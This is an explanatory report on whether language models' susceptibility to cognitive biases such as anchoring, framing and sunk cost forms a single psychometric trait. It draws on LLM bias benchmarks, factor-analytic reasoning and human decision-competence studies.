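# Whether cognitive bias susceptibility in language models forms a coherent trait

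## What a cognitive bias is and how susceptibility is scored

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory, or the requirement that two descriptions of the same situation get the same answer. Since the 1970s psychologists have catalogued dozens of such biases in people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing and give many of the same skewed answers when researchers ask them the psychologists' questions. Susceptibility is a score for how strongly a person or model shows a given bias. A single number might describe how rational a model's answers are, but only if models that score high on one bias tend to score high on the others. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, treat psychological attributes in models as patterns of response,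 without claiming that a mental state underlies them, and this report uses "susceptibility" in the same sense.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error, meaning that it pushes answers in a direction an observer can predict beforehand. Someone who guesses wildly errs in every direction, so over many questions the errors roughly cancel.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among participants who got 10 and 45 percent among those who got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.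 The norm is that the number should not affect the estimate, because a random number contains no information about the United Nations.

Framing effects arise when the wording of a choice changes the decision. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) contains the best-known example, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and 76 percent took the certain option. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 13 percent took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not reverse when the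 viewer moves.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to carry on with something because one has already put money, time or effort into it. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) discuss a test in which participants imagine that they have paid $6.95 to watch a film in a hotel room and that it looks bad after five minutes. They are asked whether they would keep watching or switch channels, and then asked again about the same film if it were free. The $6.95 is gone whatever they do, so the two answers should agree.

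### Errors of belief and departures in preference

Defining and scoring a bias both presuppose a norm. The essay *Inquiry under bounds* describes a "Standard Picture" of rationality, in which a rational agent has logically consistent beliefs, degrees of confidence that obey the probability calculus, and preferences that satisfy certain axioms. The requirements on belief and on preference have rather different standing.

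Base rate neglect is an error of belief. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches of people drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Under Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds that someone is an engineer after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor L, which measures how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both sets of participants read the same sketch, so L is the same, and the odds should be L × (70/30) in one condition and L × (30/70) in the other. The first is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44, times the second, whatever the value of L. Participants gave essentially the same probabilities in both conditions. Both sets answered about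 0.5 even for a sketch written to convey nothing about the man's profession.

Conjunction errors break an even simpler rule, that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The Macmillan textbook page *Judgmental Heuristics* gives the stock example, in which people judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable, even if it suits Linda better. People also overrate conjunctions when they bet. In one experiment, most participants preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red to a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The probability of winning was 0.48 for the first bet and 0.50 for the second.

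The norm for loss aversion is much less clear. The term means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, as when somebody turns down a coin toss that would win or lose the same sum. No theorem makes this a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman held that how people ought to choose depends on how outcomes feel. If losing $50 hurts more than winning $50 pleases, a person who refuses the toss may be forecasting their own feelings correctly. This defence does not obviously apply to a language model, because nobody has established that a model feels anything about money. But it is also unclear what a model's attitude to losses ought to be.

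Whether a bias concerns beliefs or preferences does not fully determine whether the norm it violates is settled. Framing concerns preferences, yet few people defend choosing differently between two descriptions that they recognise as equivalent. For beliefs, Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that consistency alone is too weak a test, because a gambler who thinks tails is "due" can hold consistent probabilities and still be wrong about coins. Some "biases" may also be sensible shortcuts according to the large literature on bounded rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as covering accounts of effective behaviour that depart from the assumptions of perfect rationality. Any score that averages base rate neglect with loss aversion combines wrong answers with what may only be a preference.

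### Control and treatment prompts

A single answer often isn't enough to show whether a model is biased. If a model puts 60 percent of a budget into advertising, we can't tell whether an anchor influenced that choice. Researchers therefore use pairs of prompts, a control prompt and a treatment prompt that differs from it only in the element meant to cause the bias.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of such pairs in common use, with 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring case, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company and chooses what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The treatment prompt adds only the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent.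 In the framing test, the control prompt gives a figure in its favourable form and the treatment prompt gives the complement, just as a supplier might be called 90 percent punctual or 10 percent late. The model rates what it has read on a seven-point scale.

The benchmark does not test sunk cost in the hotel-film sense, and its closest test is for escalation of commitment. The prompt describes a past decision that now looks wrong and asks how willing the model is to change it. The control prompt attributes the decision to the model, and the treatment prompt attributes it to somebody else. This varies responsibility for the decision rather than money spent, as in the hotel test, and a model could easily show one effect without the other. Other pairs of prompts have no neutral version. For status quo bias, the two prompts swap which option is labeled as the current state of affairs, and a model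 shows bias if its preference follows the label.

The test for loss aversion has the model choose between a certain gain of a and a gamble with equal chances of winning λa or losing a. Consistently choosing the certain gain counts as loss aversion. The published design requires λ to be greater than 2 and describes the gamble as the better option in expectation, but the gamble's expected value is (λ − 1)a/2, which exceeds a only when λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5, for example, the certain gain is worth more on average, so choosing it is reasonable. When λ is above 3, risk aversion would produce the same choice.

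Models make better subjects than people in one respect, because they can answer both versions of a problem without remembering the first. A person may remember the first version when answering the second, and most people like to be consistent. Aczel and colleagues note that framing effects are weaker when the same person sees both versions than when separate groups see one each, and that some researchers leave a week between the two to let memory fade. Malberg and colleagues give the model the two prompts in independent calls, so it has no access to its first answer when it produces the second.

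### From answers to a score

In its simple form, the benchmark's score for one pair is

m = k(a1 − a2) / max(a1, a2)

Here a1 is the number of the option chosen under the control prompt, a2 is the number chosen under the treatment prompt, and max(a1, a2) is the larger of the two. The constant k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. If a model rates the punctual supplier 5 and the late one 3, with k = 1, then m = (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40. If it gave both the same rating, m would be 0, and if it preferred the late supplier, m would be negative. Scores lie between −1 and 1. For tests in which an answer's distance from a reference value matters, a fuller version of the formula first calculates that distance for each answer.

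Because the score divides by the larger answer, a model that tends to answer low on the scale gets larger scores for the same shifts. A two-step drop scores 0.29 from 7 to 5, 0.40 from 5 to 3, and 0.67 from 3 to 1. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused some of the benchmark's prompts with a score that avoids this: k × (treatment answer − control answer), averaged over repeated runs and divided by n − 1, where n is the number of options. On a seven-point scale, any two-step move then has a size of 2/6, or 0.33.

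The two formulas subtract in opposite orders, so the same k gives scores with opposite signs. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's values of k as specified, and found that the framing effect went in the opposite direction from humans in all seven models tested. Malberg and colleagues found that it went in the same direction as humans on average. The order of subtraction could explain some of that disagreement.

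Kraishan also separates the sign of a score from its size, since a model that an irrelevant detail pushes the "wrong" way is still sensitive to that detail. Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, objects to a widely used framing score that takes the absolute difference between the two answers, because the theory predicts a direction. Signed scores, however, can average to zero for a model that has strong biases in opposite directions on different items. Absolute scores count noise as bias. In Malberg and colleagues' test, a baseline that picked options at random averaged about zero on signed scores but 0.54 on absolute scores, higher than any of the twenty real models.

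Numerical estimates allow a more natural measure. Berthet's anchoring score is how far a person's estimate moves toward the anchor, as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the anchor. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after seeing an anchor of 60 scores 0.5. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) adapts a related index to language models, using a logarithmic scale.

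The other common score is the share of biased answers on multiple-choice items. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives three options per item that differ in how much bias they express. A model that picks the biased option on 30 of 100 items scores 0.30. This score is easy to read, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, and it has to be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare the same two texts twice, once with a note that most people preferred the first and once with a note that most preferred the second. They counted a pair as biased if the model sided with the majority both times. GPT-3.5 did so in 52 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected from random picking (½ × ½) and zero for a model that ignored the notes and chose the same text each time.

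An answer can also be wrong without showing the bias being tested. Aczel and colleagues describe a gambler who has just won three times on a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. Someone who now expects worse odds than one in ten commits the gambler's fallacy. Someone who expects better odds is wrong in the opposite direction, so a scorer who marks both answers as errors is no longer measuring the gambler's fallacy. In the hotel film example, a few people may likewise watch the free film and abandon the one they paid for, which is inconsistent but not a sunk cost effect.

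### Three claims that often run together

A researcher can use these scores to make three different claims: that models show biases on average, that some models are more biased than others, and that models more prone to one bias, such as anchoring, also tend to be more prone to others, such as framing. Only the third claim concerns a coherent trait, and neither of the others implies it. Berthet makes the related point that experiments comparing group averages can leave the false impression that all people are biased, and to the same extent.

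The invented scores below show how far apart the claims are.

| Model | Anchoring | Framing, if differences line up | Framing, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both framing columns contain the same four numbers, so they have the same average, 0.4, and the same spread. But one column correlates perfectly with anchoring, while the other has zero correlation with it. Readers of a paper that reported only averages and ranges could not distinguish the two cases.

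Research on language models began with the claim about averages. According to Kraishan, Binz and Schulz gave classic psychology vignettes to GPT-3, a model released in 2020, and found several human-like errors, and Hagendorff and colleagues later found that some intuitive biases of the early GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Much larger test batteries followed, but most still report how biased models are one bias at a time.

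In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four families of bias and found some bias in every family. The models differed in susceptibility, but their order was not consistent across biases. Qwen2.5-72B shifted least on the judgment items, by 2.7 percentage points against 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B, but its choices depended on the order of presentation in 66 percent of comparisons, the highest rate of the three. Huang and colleagues call the overall pattern robust because response biases were strongest and social biases weakest in all three models. The models could share this ranking of biases even if a model's score on one family did not predict its score on another.

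## What would make susceptibility a single trait

A trait is a stable property of an individual that shows across tasks, wordings and occasions and differs between individuals. A set of bias scores can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The ranking of the three models that Huang and colleagues tested changed from one family of bias to the next, which we would not expect if one trait lay behind all of them. But three models are too few to rule out a trait, and even a perfectly consistent ranking would not have shown what produced it.

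### Conditions for a trait

Susceptibility scores have to be repeatable. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, while a measure of individual differences is reliable only if it ranks individuals consistently. In the Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and this effect almost always replicates. Yet when Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, on seven well-known tasks including Stroop, the reliability of their measures averaged only about 0.45. If nearly everyone shows an effect to the same degree, there is little difference between people to measure, and their ranking mostly reflects noise. A framing effect that every language model showed equally would likewise give no reliable ranking of models. Scores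 can also vary because a model answers identical prompts inconsistently, as every model tested on classic bias tasks did in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025).

Different tests of the same bias also have to agree. Aczel and colleagues collected three published versions of each of seven bias tasks and gave 527 participants one version of every task. On the sunk cost task, 62 percent resisted the bias in one version, 75 percent in another and 30 percent in the third. Those differences could just mean that some versions are harder. More worryingly, the versions correlated differently with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The correlations were 0.09, 0.23 and −0.18, so more reflective people tended to do better on one sunk cost problem and worse on another. If tests of sunk cost disagree about who is susceptible, the correlation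 between sunk cost and framing will depend on which sunk cost test the researcher picks.

For susceptibility to be a single trait, scores on different biases have to correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Aczel and colleagues gave people one of two batteries of 13 bias tasks and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly a test's items correlate and how many there are. Alpha was 0.37 for one battery and 0.23 for the other, which implies average correlations between tasks of only about 0.04 and 0.02.

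Any structure in the correlations should recur in new samples and with new wordings. In the same experiment, anchoring formed its own factor in one battery but shared a factor with base rate neglect in the other. Correlations can also change from one group of models to another. In an analysis of ability benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, with the general factor removed, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at 0.13 among models from the following six months. Each period contained only a handful of models, so chance may explain much of the drop.

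Scores on almost any set of tests will correlate if some test-takers are more able than others, so susceptibility is a single trait only if bias scores still correlate after controlling for general ability. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports document-reading scores that fail the equivalent condition. Across 45 models, scores on different tasks correlated at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.09 after controlling for each model's general ability, measured as its mean score on the remaining tasks. A study of bias would need to measure ability with separate benchmarks, because controlling one bias score for the mean of the others would remove the shared susceptibility the study was looking for.

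Finally, a trait should predict behaviour outside the test. A model with a high framing score should give different purchasing advice when a supplier advertises its punctuality than when a critic reports its delays. Ye and colleagues review evidence that such predictions often fail for other attributes. The values models express in forced-choice tests often differ from those they express in conversations with users, and researchers have found similar gaps for personality and morality.

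### The one-factor model

The simplest mathematical version of a single trait is the one-factor model. In the notation of *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, it is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is an individual's score on bias i, η is the individual's position on the factor, and λᵢ is the loading, or how strongly that bias depends on the factor. The last term, εᵢ, is everything unique to that score, including noise. The model assumes that the unique parts of different scores are unrelated.

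If a single factor is the only thing two biases have in common, and the factor and all the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two biases is the product of their loadings. Suppose anchoring loads at 0.7, framing at 0.6 and sunk cost at 0.5. Anchoring and framing then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, anchoring and sunk cost at 0.35, and framing and sunk cost at 0.30. The factor accounts for the square of each loading, or 49, 36 and 25 percent of the variance in the three scores, an average of about 37 percent. The other 63 percent is specific to each bias or is noise. So even a fairly strong factor would leave a lot unexplained, and anchoring scores would account for only 18 percent of the variance in framing scores (0.42²).

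A real test of this model needs at least four biases, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. If a fourth bias loads at 0.4, it will correlate with the others at 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. Four biases can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs gives the same product each time: 0.42 × 0.20, 0.35 × 0.24 and 0.28 × 0.30 all equal 0.084. If these products differ in real data by more than chance allows, one factor is not enough.

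### How noise hides a correlation

Correlations between real scores will usually be smaller than the correlations between the properties they measure. The formula, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If anchoring and framing truly correlate at 0.5 across models, but their scores have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.20, or about 0.22. Someone who took that figure at face value would conclude that the two biases share 5 percent of their variance, when they share 25 percent.

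The formula can also be used in reverse to correct an observed correlation for unreliability. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of the ability to hold back a response, and the correction raised it to 0.90. They treat such figures as rough estimates, which is reasonable because the correction also magnifies chance error. In the anchoring and framing example, it divides the observed correlation by 0.45, more than doubling it, including any part due to chance.

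Bias scores are especially exposed to this problem because most are differences between a control answer and a treatment answer. Subtraction removes the stable differences between models that the two answers share, but keeps the noise from both. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.7 across models, which is plausible if some models give higher ratings than others. If the answers vary equally and their noise is independent, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33.

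Researchers can measure a model's susceptibility more reliably by asking the same question many times and averaging the results. If one run has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six runs has a reliability of 6 × 0.4/(1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8. However, averaging only reduces the randomness in how a model picks its words. A model set to always choose the most probable next word may give the same answer every time and still give a different one when somebody rewords the question. A reliability estimate therefore needs to cover different items and wordings as well as repeated runs.

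Measurement errors can raise correlations as well as lower them. For example, a tendency to give high ratings can make unrelated scores correlate, which is why test designers include reverse-keyed items.

### One factor, several factors, or both

Positive correlations can also arise when a single score would be a poor summary. Suppose three biases concern probability (base rate neglect, conjunction errors and the gambler's fallacy) and three concern choice (framing, sunk cost and status quo bias), with correlations of 0.25 within each group and 0.09 across groups. One factor cannot produce this pattern, because all six biases would need loadings of 0.5 to correlate at 0.25 within their groups, and they would then correlate at 0.25 across groups as well.

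A model with two correlated factors exactly fits correlations of 0.25 between biases in the same group and 0.09 between biases in different groups. If each bias loads at 0.5 on its own group's factor and the two factors correlate at 0.36, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within a group and 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.09 between groups.

A bifactor model, which combines a general factor with specific factors, also fits the correlations exactly. In this model, each bias loads at 0.3 on a factor common to all six and at 0.4 on an uncorrelated factor for its own group. The correlation is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 within groups and 0.3² = 0.09 across them. We therefore cannot determine from the correlations whether there is a general factor or only two related tendencies. Even if there is a general factor, the sum of the six bias scores would be a poor measure of it, because the factor would account for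 only about 30 percent of the sum's variance.

Scores can also cluster because of how the test is written. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that apparent subscales may partly reflect overlapping content or parallel wording. This is an obvious risk for bias benchmarks that generate hundreds of prompts from one template.

The choice of structure may matter less if the goal is only to rank individuals. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* extracted a general factor of mental disorder from one-factor, higher-order and bifactor models, and the scores from the three models correlated very highly with one another. But mental disorders are strongly intercorrelated, and the same agreement would be less likely where the correlations are as weak as 0.09.

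### Why a first principal component proves little

Many analyses of language models use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. Some weighted sum always varies most, so a first principal component exists even when the scores are unrelated. With eight unrelated biases and 20 models, chance correlations would typically give the first component about a quarter of the total variance, which is twice an equal share of one-eighth.

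If every correlation is positive, every score also gets a positive weight, and the component looks just like a general factor. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes Van Bork and colleagues, who conclude that this pattern of correlations, called a positive manifold, will support a general factor model whether or not such a factor exists. A strict one-factor model can still fail the test of four correlations above, but an analyst can then add specific factors and keep the general one.

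A better test is whether the component is larger than chance would produce and remains after removing obvious confounders. Krakauer applied both tests to ability scores. In 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. But later models tended to score higher on all five, and release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component still explained 77 percent, far more than in randomly shuffled data. Bias scores need the same tests, since developers could have reduced several unrelated biases over the same few years.

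Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. Most of this average follows from the arithmetic of the subtraction. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five leftover scores must sum to nearly zero, which alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. Individual correlations that differ from this average are more informative, such as the 0.59 that remained between mathematics and science.

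### What counts as one individual

The individual in a human study is obviously a person, but in a language model study it could be a model, a checkpoint (one saved state of a model during training), a persona that a prompt tells the model to adopt, or even a single run.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each model as a population. They collected about 400 sets of answers to two personality questionnaires from each of three OpenAI models, varying the randomness of the output, and compared them with answers from 365 people. One model answered some items identically every time, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. The other two did not reproduce the expected human factors on either questionnaire, although the standard six-factor structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. Peereboom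 and colleagues warn that because a model will always generate some response, a researcher can compute an average score for a trait that the model may not have.

Their result concerns variation between runs of the same model, so it provides little evidence about how models differ from one another. Anchoring and framing could be unrelated from run to run within each model and still correlate strongly across models, or the reverse. Similarly, some of the studies that Ye and colleagues review create hundreds of simulated participants by telling one model to play different people. If the "careless" personas do worse on every bias, this may only show how the model portrays careless people.

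A test of whether some models are more rational than others should treat each model, with a fixed version and fixed settings, as one individual. Repeated runs and reworded prompts then count as repeated measurements of that individual. Checkpoints from one training run are more like one person at different ages than like different people.

Separately released models are not independent, because developers often build new models by further training existing ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models that share the Llama-7B design and found that they fell into only six family trees. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), the average score of related models correlated at 0.37 with a model's actual performance. Related models may also be sensitive to similar wording. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they changed each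 model's responses. The rankings correlated at 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, and close to zero between models from different families.

Models from different companies can also resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models in general. If the best models are converging, any bias score will vary less between them.

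Researchers have tried to deal with this by discarding near-duplicates. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) cut 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591 by removing those with nearly identical results, then those with the same number of parameters and similar names. Their findings were much the same in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is somewhat reassuring. But models with very different names can descend from the same parent, so the 591 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

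A rough formula shows how much relatedness can cost. If n models come in families of size m, they carry about as much information about a correlation as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

independent models, where a and b measure how closely family members resemble each other on the two biases, from 0 to 1. Forty models in eight families of five, with a resemblance of 0.5 on both biases, are worth 40/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 20 independent models. If family members were identical, they would be worth eight.

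Samples of 20 to 60 models are small even before this discount. A study needs about 85 independent cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance threshold. According to Hedge and colleagues, the number rises to 239 if both measures have a reliability of 0.6. With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

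The average of many correlations can be estimated more precisely than a single correlation. Eight biases give 28 pairs, and if the biases were unrelated, the average correlation across 30 independent models would rarely be more than 0.07 from zero. A study of this size could therefore detect a weak positive manifold, though it could not show which biases load most heavily or whether there are two factors instead of one. This only works if the models are close to independent, because a few large model families could produce the same average by themselves.

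### A cause or a computed index

Even if bias scores met all of these statistical conditions, it would still be unclear whether a factor caused the scores or merely summarised them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If we take readings from several mediocre thermometers in many places, factor analysis will recover temperature, which causes the readings to rise and fall together. An economic index is calculated from the state of many companies, but it does not cause any of them to prosper.

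Positive correlations can arise without a common cause. Krakauer mentions Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory of human intelligence, in which different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If eight bias tests each depended on a random 30 percent of a thousand unrelated skills, any two tests would share about 30 percent of their skills and correlate at about 0.3. The one-factor model would fit almost perfectly, although probably no skill would affect all eight tests.

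Interventions test for a single trait better than correlations do. If one factor causes the scores, anything that changes it should change all the biases in proportion to their loadings. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that more detailed prompts improved models' resistance to availability bias, the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind, by up to 14.9 percent, but reduced their resistance to overattribution by up to 8.8 percent. More detailed prompts therefore don't improve rationality in general. The biases could still have a common cause, since the extra detail may have acted on what is unique to each bias.

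An index can be useful without measuring a single underlying cause, as price indexes are. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) averages scores from different scales, with bias scores reversed, into a single score from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). The components of such an average need not correlate. Removing hindsight bias from a rationality index changes what the index measures and could reorder the models, whereas removing one of several thermometers still leaves a measure of temperature.

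## What human studies found about a rationality factor

Psychologists began studying how people's biases correlate partly to settle an argument about whether humans are irrational. Some theorists defended human rationality by treating errors on bias tasks as momentary lapses, which even someone who knows the right rule can make. Keith Stanovich and Richard West pointed out that such lapses are random, so a person who makes an error on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another. They tested people on eight reasoning tasks. In one, people judged whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was plainly false. In another, they weighed a large survey of car buyers against a single friend's emotional testimony. In two studies, correlations between task scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.40.

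Correlations that high could come from differences in general reasoning ability, but not from random lapses. Stanovich and West also claimed such correlations only for certain kinds of tasks.

### The decision-making competence battery

In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, or A-DMC, which became the main evidence for a general factor. Decision-making competence here means skill at following normative principles across a set of decision tasks. UBC Sauder's *Adult – Decision Making Competence* lists the original seven:

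- Resistance to framing. People rate the same choice twice, once described in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, with other tasks in between.
- Resistance to sunk costs. In one item, they have ordered a big dessert, are now full, and say whether they would go on eating.
- Consistency in risk perception. For example, the chance of having a car accident next year and the chance of driving accident-free should add up to 100 percent.
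- Under/overconfidence. People answer true-or-false questions and rate how sure they are. The score falls as the gap grows between their average confidence and the share they got right.
- Applying decision rules. People pick the DVD player that suits a shopper with a stated rule, such as wanting only the top rating for brand reliability.
- Recognizing social norms. They estimate how many of 100 people their age would say that it is sometimes acceptable to steal, or to do various other things, and the score compares their ranking of these behaviours with the real one.
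- Path independence. This tests whether people's preferences about a coin toss change when it follows an earlier toss.

The developers later dropped the path independence task, which had low reliability and barely correlated with the others. One of the six remaining tasks, choosing a DVD player by a stated rule, hardly involves a bias.

*Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students* (Bavolar, 2013) reprints the results from the original participants, who were adults aged 18 to 88, about three-quarters of them women. The reliabilities of the six tasks ranged from 0.54 for sunk costs to 0.77 for under/overconfidence. The 15 correlations between tasks averaged 0.21, and the highest was 0.43, between applying decision rules and consistency in risk perception. Resistance to framing and resistance to sunk costs, the two tasks closest to the classic bias experiments, correlated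 at −0.01.

A single factor accounted for 30 percent of the variance in the seven original tasks. Applying decision rules (the DVD task) was the best measure of the factor, with a loading of 0.80, and sunk costs was the weakest, at 0.23. The developers preferred a two-factor solution that grouped sunk costs, social norms and path independence. Bavolar notes that this grouping doesn't correspond to the skills behind the tasks, or to whether a task is scored for accuracy or consistency.

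The A-DMC's developers also wrote a Decision Outcome Inventory, which asks people whether they have experienced events that can follow from poor decisions. According to *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, the serious ones include bankruptcy. People with higher overall A-DMC scores reported better outcomes (r = 0.29), and the relationship held after controlling for age, socioeconomic status and cognitive ability. This correlation accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in outcomes, which is respectable for a one-hour paper test. However, the A-DMC also correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of nonverbal reasoning, and at 0.50 with reading comprehension. Resistance to framing was the only one of the six tasks that did not correlate with the outcomes.

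Replications have agreed that scores on the different tasks correlate positively, but not on the details. Among Bavolar's 508 Slovak students, all 15 correlations were positive and averaged 0.26. Framing and sunk costs now correlated at 0.35, and the loading for sunk costs was 0.72, three times the original figure. The sample mixed high school and university students, and older students did better overall (r = 0.35), so differences in schooling may have raised several scores together. In China, *Measuring decision‐making competence in Chinese adults* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) supported one factor, whereas *Validation of Adult Decision-Making Competence in Chinese college students* (Liang and Zou, 2018) confirmed the original two factors.

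A trait should also be stable over time. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, using a long-running American study of drug use in which participants took a youth version of the battery at 19. Eleven years later, 146 of them took the adult version. Their overall scores on the two versions correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for two measures of cognitive ability. The table gives the single-factor loadings in three samples, the last of them the 214 people who took the adult version at 30, and each task's correlation with its earlier version.

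| Task | Loading, original US adults | Loading, Slovak students | Loading, US adults at 30 | Correlation from 19 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Consistency in risk perception | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Resistance to framing | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Recognizing social norms | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Under/overconfidence | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
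| Resistance to sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Applying decision rules was by far the most stable task. Without it, the correlation between the overall scores fell to 0.35, which is still substantial over 11 years.

Parker and colleagues put the reliability of the overall score at age 30 at 0.81. High reliability doesn't establish a single trait, because a repeatable score can still be a mixture of unrelated skills. The six tasks correlated at only 0.15 on average. With that average correlation, about half of the variance in a sum of six tasks would come from whatever they all share (6 × 0.15/(1 + 5 × 0.15) = 0.51), and most of the rest would come from repeatable skill at particular tasks. A one-factor model fitted the data very well, but even a wrong model can fit well when correlations are this weak. Parker and colleagues say that their results don't rule out several dimensions.

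### Batteries made up of biases

The A-DMC's factor may be due in large part to tasks on which careful rule-following improves scores. Researchers who used only bias tasks have mostly found less coherence.

Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, wrote new scales for seven biases and gave them to 243 undergraduates. The biases were anchoring, belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), overconfidence, hindsight bias, base rate neglect, outcome bias and the sunk cost effect. Every bias appeared as expected, and all the scales except hindsight had reliabilities above 0.70, yet the correlations between biases were all below 0.20. Factor analysis produced two factors, which Teovanovic and colleagues did not consider robust. They concluded that most of the repeatable variance in each task was unique to that task and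 that a one-factor theory of rationality was not plausible.

Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of decision-making*, thought earlier batteries were too small to decide the matter. The usual rule of thumb is that a factor needs at least three tasks, so a study with seven can support at most two factors. The researchers collected 119 biases from published classifications, picked 17 to cover the range, and tested 289 Italian students. After comparing the results with 1,000 randomly generated datasets, they settled on three uncorrelated components.

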